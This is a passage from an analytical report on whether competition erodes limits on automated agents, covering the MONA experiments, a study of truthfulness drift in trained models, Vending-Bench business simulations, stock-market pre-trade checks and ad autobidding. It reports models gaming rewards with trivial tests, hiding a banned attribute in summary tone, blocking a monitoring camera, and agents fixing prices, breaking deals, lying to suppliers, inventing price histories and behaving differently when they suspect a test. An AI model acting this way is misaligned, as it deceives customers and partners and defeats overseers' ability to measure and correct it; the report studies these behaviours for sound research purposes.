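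In one test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases, which made the second step easy. It earned more reward in training than the model trained with MONA's horizon limit, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. A software company that compared the two methods by training reward would have chosen the one that produced worse code. Training reward was a poor measure of code quality here, and the horizon limit would have helped both the company and its customers.

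The horizon limit did lower the model's score in a second test, which involved deciding on loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that a rule based on cash flow gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, while nationality gave it every time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. The MONA model got about the best score possible without it. A lender that used MONA would therefore make less money on these loans, unless it faced a penalty for discriminating. Competition threatens this kind of limit most, because the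 benefit goes to people outside the firm.

The third test used a simple grid in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. A program with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice. With γ at 0 and good approval scores, the program pushed in one box and stopped. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval scores, the program sometimes needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizon was long enough for the program to complete the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera. This suggests that a developer with imperfect overseers could loosen the limit partway, although a grid with two boxes is much simpler than a business.

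MONA's other drawbacks come from its reliance on an overseer's judgment. The approval score can't use the actual results of an action, which are often the cheapest and most accurate feedback a developer has. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated loan decisions instead of an overseer's judgment, the model again hid nationality in its summaries. The method also rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognize beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. By design, a MONA agent will almost always earn less of the reward it trains on than an ordinary agent.

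We don't know how much the method would reduce earnings in commercial work, because the three tests show only that it can lower performance, raise it or leave it almost unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because the dangers it prevents were still limited and monitoring was the better first step. A developer that adopted it for safety alone would be accepting any loss in earnings now to guard against dangers from later models.

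A similar division of labor might recover the gain in the pricing market. A manager could leave the agent's discount factor at 0 and forbid any price below $1.80. If its rival also charged $1.80, the firm would earn 0.327, as it would with a long-horizon agent. The long-horizon agents earned more because they avoided undercutting each other, not because they could predict distant events. Their gain therefore doesn't support the hypothesis that Barak and Edelman questioned, that only AI with long-term goals will be powerful in some domains. But keeping the agent's horizon short won't protect customers if the manager plans for the long term instead.

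### Honesty and winning customers

Many of the limits that competition might weaken, such as an instruction to tell the truth, restrict an agent's conduct rather than its horizon or permissions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers weakens such a rule. They told two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to stay truthful and had them write sales pitches for electronics based on real Amazon product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, compared two pitches for each product, gave their opinions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the customers' opinions.

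They did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new products, candidates and stories, and GPT-4o checked their output for misrepresentation and disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model, above 50% | False or misleading texts before training | False or misleading texts after training |
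|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The models were still instructed to be truthful, but the training rewarded whatever customers preferred, and the models followed the instruction less closely as a result. A firm could weaken a limit in this way without any manager deciding to.

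Sales gains and deceptive marketing were less closely linked than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent, while the other raised sales by 5.9 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. Both increases in deceptive marketing were also small in absolute terms. The 14 percent rise took Llama from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,000 to 26, and three checks of the untrained model's pitches had given results ranging from 18 to 25.

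More importantly for the economic objection, dishonesty can't explain most of the gain in sales. Even if each of those three extra misleading pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, together they would account for only 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag, which may have sold better because they were livelier or better organized. A firm that screened out the misleading pitches could keep most of the benefit of the training. For Qwen's social media posts, the extra falsehoods could account for up to about two fifths of the gain, so a firm might give up more of it by staying honest. GPT-4o's check may also miss exaggeration, such as a vague claim about high-quality materials.

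The results depend on the audience too. When El and Zou described the simulated customers by age, income and education instead of personality, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18 percent. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. They only read the descriptions. They didn't buy the product, find out that a claim was false, return the product or warn others, so the experiment includes the gains from a misleading pitch but almost none of the losses.

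When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the campaign task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. It had no comparable block for sales or social media. A supplier like OpenAI can therefore impose the same limit on every firm that trains its models, although a firm can still switch to an open model, as El and Zou did.

### Agents that run rival businesses

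*Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, tests conduct over a longer period. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and handles complaints, and its score is the money in its account at the end. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, where they compete for the same customers and can also email, trade with and pay each other. All the agents have the same one-year goal and the same powers, so the Arena only tests how different models choose to behave under instructions to do whatever it takes to make money, and not the effect of limiting their horizon or scope.

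The agents often choose to fix prices. Futurism reported that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In a July round, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Japanese site TechFeed reported that Sol finished the round with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

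Breaking agreements didn't clearly raise earnings in that round. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, as TechFeed also reported. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, falsely told suppliers it had better offers, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, yet it finished second, behind Sol. Kimi K3 kept nearly all its agreements and came last, but it may be a weaker business manager. The three models differ in many ways besides conduct, so we can't tell how much their conduct affected their earnings.

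A September round has a similar problem. It can't show what honesty would have cost, because all three agents deceived suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four Arena games, in which GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. The agents didn't collude, but Opus made up price histories, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol also earned the most when each agent ran a machine alone, averaging $14,428, so its success against rivals may reflect general ability.

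Results from other comparisons are mixed. GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena than Claude Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds and invented quotes. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer with a faulty item and quoted true prices to suppliers, although it did join price cartels. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better aligned than other recent Claude models and much worse at running the vending machine than Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench, which Andon Labs lists among its robotics tests, so its low earnings may have little to do with its conduct. A better test would run the same model many times against the same rivals, with and without a rule such as paying every valid refund.

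Agents may also behave differently because they know they are in a test. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper describing it. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. Its caution cost it money, but it was cautious because it suspected a test, not because anyone had set a limit. Another model that recognizes the simulation might cheat more freely because no real supplier gets hurt.

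A test with real money removes some of this doubt. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All three had to follow the same rules, including no cold outreach to customers and easy refunds. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business lost money. Same Day Funeral Programs, for example, made two sales and lost $503. Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It sold nothing, spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. An agent that did nothing would have lost nothing, so the ranking mostly reflects how little each model spent. The models also had only 77 hours to earn back the cost of finding customers.

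## Trading firms: which limits speed removed, and what restored them

Stock markets automated long before anyone sold AI agents, so they offer evidence from real competition. In the early 1990s, people still handled most trades. By 2009, trading programs run by about 2 percent of US trading firms accounted for about 70 percent of stock trading, according to an estimate in the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). Competition clearly removed some limits on these programs, but others were missing for more ordinary reasons.

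### Orders that skipped the checks

Only members of a stock exchange can send it orders, so other trading firms go through a broker that is a member. The broker is legally responsible for every order that carries its identifier. Traditionally, a client's orders passed through the broker's computers, which blocked any that looked like errors or exceeded the client's credit. These pre-trade checks are scope limits on the client's trading program, and they run automatically, without needing a person's approval.

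In the 2000s, some brokers began letting clients send orders straight to the exchange without any checks, a practice known as "unfiltered" or "naked" access. The main attraction was speed. In *Land of Sponsored Access*, Lee, an analyst at the consultancy Aite Group, reported delays of 250 to 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) with unfiltered access and 550 to 750 on a similar route with checks. Lee put the delay from a typical set of checks at about 125 microseconds, which explains only about a third of the difference. The rest presumably came from bypassing the broker's other equipment.

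The older route through a broker's trading system took 4 to 8 milliseconds, so a 125-microsecond check would have made up about 2 percent of the time. On the faster route with checks, the check made up about 19 percent. As Amdahl's law predicts, the same check accounted for more of the delay as the other steps got faster.

Aite Group estimated that unfiltered access grew from 9 percent of US stock trading in 2005 to 38 percent in 2009, as reported by Reuters and quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *"Naked Access" now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). The true share is uncertain. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned the practice, also cites a broker's range of 10 to 38 percent.

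Competition between brokers helped the practice spread. International Business Times' *Naked access trading practice breeds anxiety*, a Reuters report from before the ban, describes brokers who feared losing clients if they had to check orders more before they reached the market. An executive at the New York Stock Exchange's parent company said the demand was understandable because skipping risk controls gave traders a speed advantage. As Lee noted, access with checks also often cost more, so a broker that kept them could be slower and more expensive than its rivals.

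Even so, most brokers kept their checks. The SEC believed that most brokers with market access already came close to meeting its new rule, and its cost estimates assumed that only 69 of 1,375 would have to build controls from scratch. A few brokers probably carried so much unchecked trading because the clients who cared most about speed also traded the most. The checks therefore eroded severely in the part of the market where profits depended on microseconds, and only mildly elsewhere.

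Some firms also removed limits on their own trading. The futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million in February 2008 when a rogue trader used a terminal meant for major customers' business. The Chicago Fed reports that MF Global had removed trade limits to make trading faster. Those limits would also have protected the firm from misconduct by a human trader.

Automated errors could grow much faster. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

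### One rule for every broker

Nasdaq, one of the largest US exchanges, was the first to try to restore the checks. In January 2010 it won approval for a rule requiring brokers to have risk controls, but then delayed it until 360 days after approval. An exchange that acts alone also risks losing orders to other exchanges. The SEC wanted one standard for all exchanges, partly to prevent firms from moving business to wherever the rules were loosest.

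In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which ended unfiltered access to exchanges. A broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes, before they reach an exchange. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on a client's promise to run them. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

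Nearly all of the 47 comment letters on the proposal supported its overall aim. Brokers had a common interest in avoiding a disaster. A Morgan Stanley executive said at the conference International Business Times covered that a problem would taint everyone in the room. Lime, a broker to high-speed traders, told the SEC it applauded the plan to require checks before orders went out. Lime already sold access with checks, so the rule would hurt its rivals more than Lime. But the collective action view also predicts Lime's support, because a firm that pays for a limit gains when its rivals have to pay for it too.

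The SEC estimated that the rule would cost brokers $114.4 million at first and $112.9 million a year afterward, or about $82,000 a year for each broker. Some brokers and trading firms expected far higher costs, and one said suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year. Others warned that small brokers would lose a way to compete with large ones, and that the delay would make some small trading firms' programs useless. The SEC accepted that the rule might harm small brokers but thought the reduction in risk was worth it. It also pointed out that every broker would lose the speed advantage of unfiltered access, so none could use it against the others.

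Later evidence suggests that the market as a whole gained. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* examines the last part of the rule, which took effect in November 2011 and required brokers to verify credit and capital limits before sending an order. The checks slowed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. Firms that offer to buy and sell at posted prices then had more time to update those prices when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders. They passed the entire saving on to the people who traded with them. The checks looked like pure cost to a single broker, but they made trading cheaper for others once every broker had to run them.

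Brokers kept competing on speed, but now by making the checks faster. On the day the SEC adopted the rule, Lime Brokerage (2010) advertised a full set of pre-trade checks that added less than 10 microseconds, compared with the 125 that Lee had described as typical. Lime still asks traders on its marketing page, *Trade Execution*, whether their broker takes too long over the mandatory check. This matters for AI agents because only automatic limits can be sped up this way. Engineers can make a credit check ten times faster, but they can't do the same for a manager who has to read and understand a purchase order. If a law required both, firms would have a steady reason to improve the automatic check and make the manager's approval a formality.

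The SEC also had the advantage that orders reach US stock exchanges through registered brokers, so it could impose the limit there. A trading firm that left to avoid Rule 15c3-5 would have to give up trading on US exchanges. This reduced the risk, raised by the Chicago Fed, that restrictions in one jurisdiction might drive firms to another with weaker controls. Few regulators of AI agents will have this advantage. An oven maker's purchasing agent, for example, emails its orders to hundreds of suppliers, with no licensed firm in between.

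### A race that no firm could leave alone

Rule 15c3-5 put a check on every broker's orders, but firms still raced to be first. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained the race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). In one of their examples, investors can invest in the S&P 500 index of large US companies through a futures contract that trades in Chicago or a fund that trades in New York. When the futures price jumps, the posted prices for the fund are briefly out of date. Fast traders try to buy or sell at the old price, while the firm that posted it tries to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins, even by a millionth of a second.

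Budish, Cramton and Shim found that the typical window for this trade shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit on each opportunity hardly changed, although competition usually reduces that too. Firms were spending more and more to win about the same profit. In 2010, for example, Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

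A simplified version of their model shows why the prize doesn't shrink. Suppose N equally fast firms watch the same news. One posts prices, and the others try to trade against those prices whenever they go out of date. Ordinary investors trade with the posting firm a times an hour and pay half the spread, s/2, each time. (The spread is the gap between the posted buying and selling prices.) Price jumps come b times an hour, and an out-of-date price costs the posting firm L if someone else gets there first. The posting firm cancels in time with probability 1/N, and each of the others has the same chance of winning. Firms are equally willing to do either job when

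a × s/2 − b × L × (N − 1)/N = b × L/N

which simplifies to

a × s/2 = b × L

The spread doesn't depend on how many firms compete or how fast they are. If investors trade 50 times an hour, and prices jump 5 times an hour at a cost of 2 cents a share each time, half the spread has to be 0.2 cents whether the race takes a second or a microsecond. Investors pay for the race through the spread, so faster equipment doesn't reduce what they pay.

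But no firm can safely stop buying faster equipment. Suppose two firms compete for race profits of $10 million a year, and a faster link costs $3 million a year. If neither buys the link, each wins half the races and earns $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race and earns $7 million, while the other earns nothing. If both buy it, they split the races and earn $2 million each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it recurs with each new generation of equipment.

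To find out how much money was at stake, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all (*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, 2021). Earlier researchers didn't have this type of data, which includes failed orders. Ordinary market data leave those out, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers.

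Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest British companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. An average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races when measured a second later. But races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in these companies. They estimated that the prizes came to about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Their worldwide range was $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, based on nine weeks of data from one exchange.

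Firms in this race stopped having people approve individual orders, because a person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin. No later rule restored human approval. Rule 15c3-5 restored automatic checks, and people still design the programs, set their limits and shut them down.

Some slower firms stayed in business. The six most active firms won 82 percent of the races, but firms outside that group posted 58 percent of the prices that the winners traded against. These firms lost money when their prices were out of date, but they could cover the losses by charging investors a wider spread.

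### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed stocks, had to comply with Rule 15c3-5 from 2011. In August 2012 it suffered the kind of failure the rule was meant to prevent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to software called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the whole order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. If anyone switched it on after that change, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

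In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and used the same on-off flag. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that a server had been missed.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted stocks and $3.15 billion of short positions in others, and lost more than $460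 million on them.

Knight had limits, but they couldn't stop the orders. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that would block an order, and the positions reached more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people to watch the screen, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another control capped order prices but didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had.

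Knight also checked orders before they reached the faulty system, but it had no adequate check on the orders that system sent out. An oven maker would make the same mistake if it reviewed every request its staff sent to the purchasing agent but never compared those requests with the orders the agent placed.

Knight's annual review wouldn't have found the problem either. According to the SEC (2013), it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and didn't cover what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. By then it had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

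Branwen cites Knight's losses as a result of the pressure to take people out of the loop, but the findings support this only in part. Speed explains why nobody approved each order and why the losses grew so fast, but neglect explains Knight's other failures better than competition does. Knight left old code on its servers, ignored the emails and had no second technician check the installation, though that check would not have slowed any trade. It also lacked a limit that would have blocked the orders automatically. Such a limit might have added a few microseconds, but Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

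The case also shows that a fine may matter little. Knight's penalty was less than 3 percent of what it lost on the trades, so the risk of such losses gave it a much stronger reason than the law did to install better controls. It still didn't install them, probably because it had never had a failure of this size before.

Other brokers have continued to break the rule. *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021) counted about $80 million in fines over the rule's first decade. It also complained that firms had to piece together the rule's meaning from enforcement cases and scattered guidance. *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that still haven't set reasonable order limits or credit thresholds. Fines of $8 million a year are small next to the SEC's estimate of $113 million a year for compliance,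 but this doesn't settle whether the rule deters violations, because the penalty condition depends on what a violator can expect to pay, and most brokers aren't violators. The rule may have ended the sale of access without checks, but not the use of poor checks, because selling unchecked access is much harder to hide.

### Pauses, delays and auctions

Some remedies apply to the whole market instead of to each firm's controls. On May 6, 2010, US stock prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered. Staff at the SEC and the US futures regulator traced the start of the fall to a program selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program's only limit kept its sales to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, and it had no limit on price or time. As other traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

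Many firms' own limits then made things worse. Their systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, which protected each firm but left few buyers in the market. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. A limit that is sensible for one firm can therefore do harm when every firm's limit takes effect at once, without coordination.

The SEC, FINRA and the exchanges responded with circuit breakers for individual stocks. At first, if a stock moved 10 percent within five minutes, all the exchanges stopped trading it for five minutes. No firm could have created such a pause by itself, because the others would have kept trading. Human as well as automated mistakes soon triggered the breakers. The SEC reports that order entry errors did so for the Washington Post Company in June 2010 and for Progress Energy in September. The pause also gives people time to think, but only after prices have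 moved sharply.

Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, a function that immediately cancels any or all of their outstanding orders. The switch lets people intervene in a market that moves too fast for them to approve trades in advance, but someone still has to decide to use it. Knight's managers saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

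Exchanges can also slow trading down on purpose. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update certain orders before a fast trader can exploit an old price. IEX adopted the delay when its rivals had none, and has stayed in business with a small share of US trading. So a limit that doesn't bind every firm can survive if some customers prefer it. But the effects depend on how the delay is designed. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha delayed orders that would trade immediately but let some firms avoid the delay when they posted prices. Those firms earned more on TSX Alpha, while the cost of trading rose across the whole Canadian market.

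Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough remedy called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price. A firm that is 5 microseconds faster would gain from its speed only when news arrived in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, which is one part in 20,000. If the news arrived earlier, all the firms that saw it would be in the same auction and have to compete on price.

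Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. They divided the cost of the races, about 0.0053 percent of the value traded outside them, by the average spread of just over 0.03 percent. Some European markets run batch auctions alongside ordinary trading, but the large stock exchanges still process orders one at a time. The firms that win races could lose billions of dollars a year if this changed, and exchanges sell those firms fast data and space for their computers next to the exchange's own. Companies that profit from the race may not introduce a limit on it, even when they are the ones able to and most of the market would benefit.

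### From trading programs to AI agents

Competition in trading removed human approval and, for a time, automatic checks, but it did not reward firms for giving their programs broad permissions or distant goals. A program that wins races watches a few prices, sends and cancels orders, and trades for profits made or lost within seconds. It would lose races if an extra ability slowed it by 10 microseconds. This fits Drexler's claim that pressure for efficiency makes systems narrower, and it doesn't support the claim that competition lengthens an agent's horizon. Trading is therefore good evidence that firms drop approval steps when speed decides who wins, but not that they will drop every kind of limit.

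Language models may lead trading firms toward agents with looser limits on memory and time horizon than programs built for speed races. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ordinary trading algorithms, which carry out fixed strategies, with agents that break a broad goal into steps, choose tools and change strategy as markets change. It describes a research system, FINMEM, that keeps daily news, quarterly reports and annual reports in separate layers of long-term memory. Firms can also train such agents on rewards that add up over many periods.

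Some designs include caution in the goal itself. Aldridge and colleagues describe agents whose reward is the return divided by volatility, a measure of how much prices swing. A 2 percent return in a market with 10 percent volatility earns the same reward as a 1 percent return in one with 5 percent volatility. The agent therefore has a reason to hold less when volatility rises. A firm that dislikes risk would want this limit whatever its rivals did.

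Language models usually take seconds to reach a decision, so they can't compete in races that last microseconds. They are more useful for choosing what to hold over days or months, when the delay from human approval matters little. If an agent recommends shares to hold for three months, a manager who takes ten minutes to review the choice uses less than a twentieth of 1 percent of the trading time. Firms should therefore feel much less pressure to drop approval steps than they did with high-speed programs. They may feel more pressure to drop limits on an agent's time horizon, because they would be paying for its judgment about the months ahead.

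Existing rules apply to some of what these agents do. Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker has to check an AI agent's orders as it would any others, because the rule depends on market access and not on what produced an order. The EU's kill-switch duty covers any program that decides the details of orders with little or no human involvement. Neither rule limits an agent's memory, how far ahead its goals extend, or the range of information it can use. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond their authority, and it suggests that firms consider where to keep a person involved and how to restrict what an agent can do. Neither these suggestions nor Rule 15c3-5 requires a person to approve an agent's trades.

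## Advertisers: from manual bids to automated campaigns

Advertisers used to set their own bids, but most now leave this to software. Unlike in stock trading, the company that runs the auction usually also supplies the bidding software. So when advertisers lose control over something, the cause may be pressure from rivals or a decision by the platform.

### Bidding cycles at GoTo and Overture

In the late 1990s the search engine GoTo, later renamed Overture, began auctioning places among its search results. The highest bidder for a search phrase got the top link, the next highest got the link below it, and so on. An advertiser paid its bid each time someone clicked on its link, and it could change the bid at any time.

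*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) explains why bids in these auctions don't settle. Suppose, using the paper's numbers, that a click is worth 80 cents to an oven maker and 60 cents to its rival, and that the minimum bid is 5 cents.

1. The rival bids 60 cents, and the oven maker takes the top link with 61.
2. The rival won't pay more than a click is worth. A lower bid gets it the same second link, so it cuts its bid to 5 cents.
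3. The oven maker can now keep the top link for 6 cents, so it cuts its bid too.
4. The rival bids 7 cents, the oven maker bids 8, and they raise each other by a cent until the price is back at about 60 cents. The rival then drops out again.

Each climb takes about 55 raises. Two firms that each changed their bids by hand twice a day would need two weeks, while programs that responded every five minutes would need less than five hours. A firm that bid by hand could keep paying 61 cents for hours after its rival had dropped its bid to 5 cents.

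Overture offered a program to do this work. The advertiser set the most it would pay for a click. The program raised the bid a cent at a time to get the best available place, and lowered it whenever it could do so without losing that place. Advertisers gave up control of each bid but kept a firm limit on the price. Edelman and Ostrovsky studied a year of bids from 2002 and 2003 for 1,000 of Overture's top search phrases, and found that bids climbed slowly and then dropped suddenly for most phrases most of the time.

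Because of the cycles, the advertiser who valued the top link most held it only about half the time. The cycles could also cost Overture money. With only one link for sale in the example, the price would average about 33 cents over a climb, although the rival was willing to pay 60. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned if it had charged each advertiser for the value that its ad took from the advertisers below it, which would give everyone a reason to bid honestly. Revenue would have been at least 7 percent higher for phrases with ten or more bidders. For the average phrase, their estimate was about a third lower, though they consider all these figures lower bounds.

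In 2002 Google adopted a simpler rule, under which each advertiser pays roughly the next-highest bid instead of its own. Yahoo, which bought Overture, later adopted a similar one. The oven maker pays about 60 cents a click whether it bids 61 or 80, so it saves nothing by trimming its bid every few minutes. Search engines had more reason than stock exchanges to change a rule that rewarded speed, because the bidding race was probably costing them money on their busiest search phrases.

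The new rule reduced the reward for constant rebidding but didn't remove it. Suppose the top link gets 100 clicks and the second gets 78, and a third advertiser bids 5 cents. The oven maker earns $20 from the top link, where it pays 60 cents a click, but $58.50 from the second, where it pays 5 cents. So it should bid less than 60 cents, and how much less depends on what its rivals do.

Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ad for ten search phrases on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes in the spring of 2005. The typical top ad lasted 14 minutes on both sites, which is hard to explain by changes in what a click was worth. Over two days on Google, one advertiser regained the top link within minutes whenever it lost it, while its rival took between 14 minutes and 16 hours to respond. The faster advertiser held the top link 98 percent of the time. In a case on Yahoo where two advertisers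 both responded quickly, they held it 58 and 42 percent of the time.

Edelman and Ostrovsky suspect that the slower Google advertiser was bidding by hand or using a slow program, but they couldn't see the bids. If they are right, fast software gave an advertiser a large advantage over a slow rival but little over another fast one. The advantage was in ad placement, though, and the top link isn't always the most profitable.

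### A budget, a target and a bid in every auction

Advertisers now rarely state a price for each phrase. With autobidding, an advertiser states a goal, such as the most sales, and limits such as a budget and a target return. Software then predicts what each opportunity to show an ad is worth and bids in every auction. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, describe the problem that the software solves. In its most common form, the software maximizes

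Σ xⱼvⱼ

while meeting two conditions:

Σ xⱼpⱼ ≤ B

Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ × Σ xⱼpⱼ

Here xⱼ is 1 if the advertiser wins auction j and 0 if it loses, vⱼ is the predicted value of winning, and pⱼ is the price. B is the budget and τ is the target return. If winners pay the next-highest bid, the advertiser does best by bidding the same multiple of the predicted value in every auction. The software lowers the multiple when it is spending too fast and raises it when it is spending too slowly.

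The formula maximizes value won, not profit, and the target applies only to the average return. Suppose the oven maker sets a target of $4 in sales per dollar of advertising. If its first $2,000 of ads brings in $16,000 of sales, and another $2,000 would bring in only $1,000 more, the software still spends the second $2,000, because the average return would be $4.25 per dollar. The oven maker loses at least $1,000 on that additional spending.

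When every advertiser uses software like this, the waste can spread to others. Suppose an ad on one search would earn an oven maker $100 before ad costs, and nobody else bids for it. An ad on a second search would earn the oven maker $1 or a bakery supplier $100. Both firms set a target return of 1, so each firm's ads must earn at least what they cost in total. The oven maker pays nothing for the first search, so its software can bid $101 for the second. It wins and pays the supplier's bid of $100. The supplier can't outbid it without paying more than $100 and missing its own target.

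| | Both firms bid what each ad is worth | Both firms use autobidding |
|---|---|---|
| Oven maker's profit | $100 | $1 |
| Bakery supplier's profit | $99 | $0 |
| Platform's revenue | $1 | $100 |
| Total value of the ads | $200 | $101 |

The total falls by almost half, which is about as far as it can fall. In 2019 Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved that once autobidders' bids have settled in auctions of this type, the ads are worth at least half of the best possible total. (This total counts the ads' value only up to what the advertisers' limits would let them pay.) *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same worst case in auctions where winners pay their own bids. This worst-case guarantee doesn't predict how much real auctions lose.

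Bids may also never settle. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a case in which three autobidders keep cycling through the same bids, as Overture's advertisers did, although a stable set of bids exists. For one common way of spreading a budget over time, the guarantee of half holds even if bids never settle.

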